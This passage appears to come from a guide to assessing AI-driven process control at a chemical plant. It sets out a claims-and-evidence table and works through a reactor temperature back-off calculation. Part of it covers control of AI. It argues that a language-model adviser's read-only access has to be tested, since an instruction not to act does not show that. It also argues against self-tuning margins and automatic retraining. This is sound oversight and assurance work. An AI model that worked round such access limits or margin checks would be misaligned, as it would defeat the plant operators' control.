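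Koelemij suggests asking what an AI can change, under which conditions, and how short the path is from its decision to a physical consequence. The assessor should start by listing every set-point and valve that each program can move. If evidence is missing, a restriction is justified when the plant can compensate by adding margin or giving the program less authority. The assessor should refuse any feature that can remove the margin that the rest of the file depends on.

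| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would not count | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soft sensor is accurate near the limit | Reference measurements in the hottest permitted conditions, on the present catalyst, with the controller running | A low average error, or an estimate that matches its target | Restrict: lower the target |
| The controller copes with changes in the plant | Closed-loop tests on an independent simulator, judged by true temperature, with faulty sensors and doubled prices | Results from another site, or a year without a trip | Approve within the tested range |
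| The objective protects the margin | A fixed constraint that includes the back-off, limits on reserves such as spare cooling, and a log of every change | A "safety term" with no stated weight | Approve the optimiser, refuse the self-tuning back-off |
| The trip is independent and adequate | Separate sensors, logic and valve, test records, and proof that the AI's account cannot write to the trip | A network diagram | Restrict: correct the trip value |
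| Staff will find drift in time | Detection delays from replayed faults, compared with the drift allowance | A dashboard, or a chart with no alarms | Restrict: measure every five weeks |
| Operators can take over | Timed drills on unannounced faults, by every crew | Training certificates, or a statement that a human is in the loop | Restrict: only crews that have passed may run the optimiser |
| New versions keep the approved margin | A comparison of each version with the margin first approved | Better accuracy than the previous version | Refuse automatic retraining, approve the bounded correction |
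| The language-model adviser cannot move the plant | Read-only access that somebody has tested | An instruction telling it not to act | Approve as read-only, refuse write access |

The target of 176.3 °C is too high because the plant's record leaves out an allowance. Suppose the owner has accepted 0.1% of the time above 180 °C, which requires a 3.1 °C allowance for ordinary variation. The correction is based on only three measurements, which adds 0.7 °C. The catalyst is still ageing, so the soft sensor may drift by another 0.5 °C in the five weeks before the next measurement. The total back-off is therefore 4.3 °C, which gives a target of 175.7 °C. Five more measurements would reduce the allowance for the correction to 0.4 °C and raise the target to 176.0 °C. If the owner had accepted 1% instead, 176.3 °C would be low enough for seven weeks. The file must therefore state the percentage the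 owner accepted and who approved it.

The trip also needs a correction, because its thermocouples can miss the peak temperature and it may not act until the bed reaches 187 °C. The owner must either show that the bed is still recoverable at that temperature or lower the trip value to 183 °C. The owner must also show that the relief system can handle a runaway with the most active catalyst the plant will use.

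The assessor should refuse the self-tuning back-off even if the soft sensor is perfect, because a lack of trips doesn't justify a smaller margin. Automatic retraining might well improve accuracy, but it would skip the comparison with the approved margin, so the supplier should submit each retrained version for approval instead.

A language-model adviser is the hardest part of the file to test. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources for Lloyd's Register Foundation in *The AI Safety Paradox* and found that growing use of advanced and general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure is likely to create risks that current assurance methods can't handle. That conclusion applies much less to a soft sensor with a few inputs, which engineers can test across its whole range. An adviser with read-only access can still cause harm through bad advice, so operators need independent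 evidence before they follow its recommendations.

An insurer also has to consider risks that don't appear in any one plant's file. If a supplier sends the same update to 40 insured plants, a mistake in it could lead to several claims in the same week. The insurer can require the supplier to release updates to a few plants at a time.

Even with these restrictions, the owner has a good reason to use the optimiser. Running at 175.7 °C instead of the 174 °C that conventional control needs is worth about 6 million euros a year.

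The assessor should therefore approve closed-loop operation at 175.7 °C once the owner has settled the trip value. Approval should end at the next catalyst change. If the plant misses a reference measurement, the target should fall automatically by 0.1 °C for each week of delay. This costs the owner 40 euros an hour in the first week and more each week after that.
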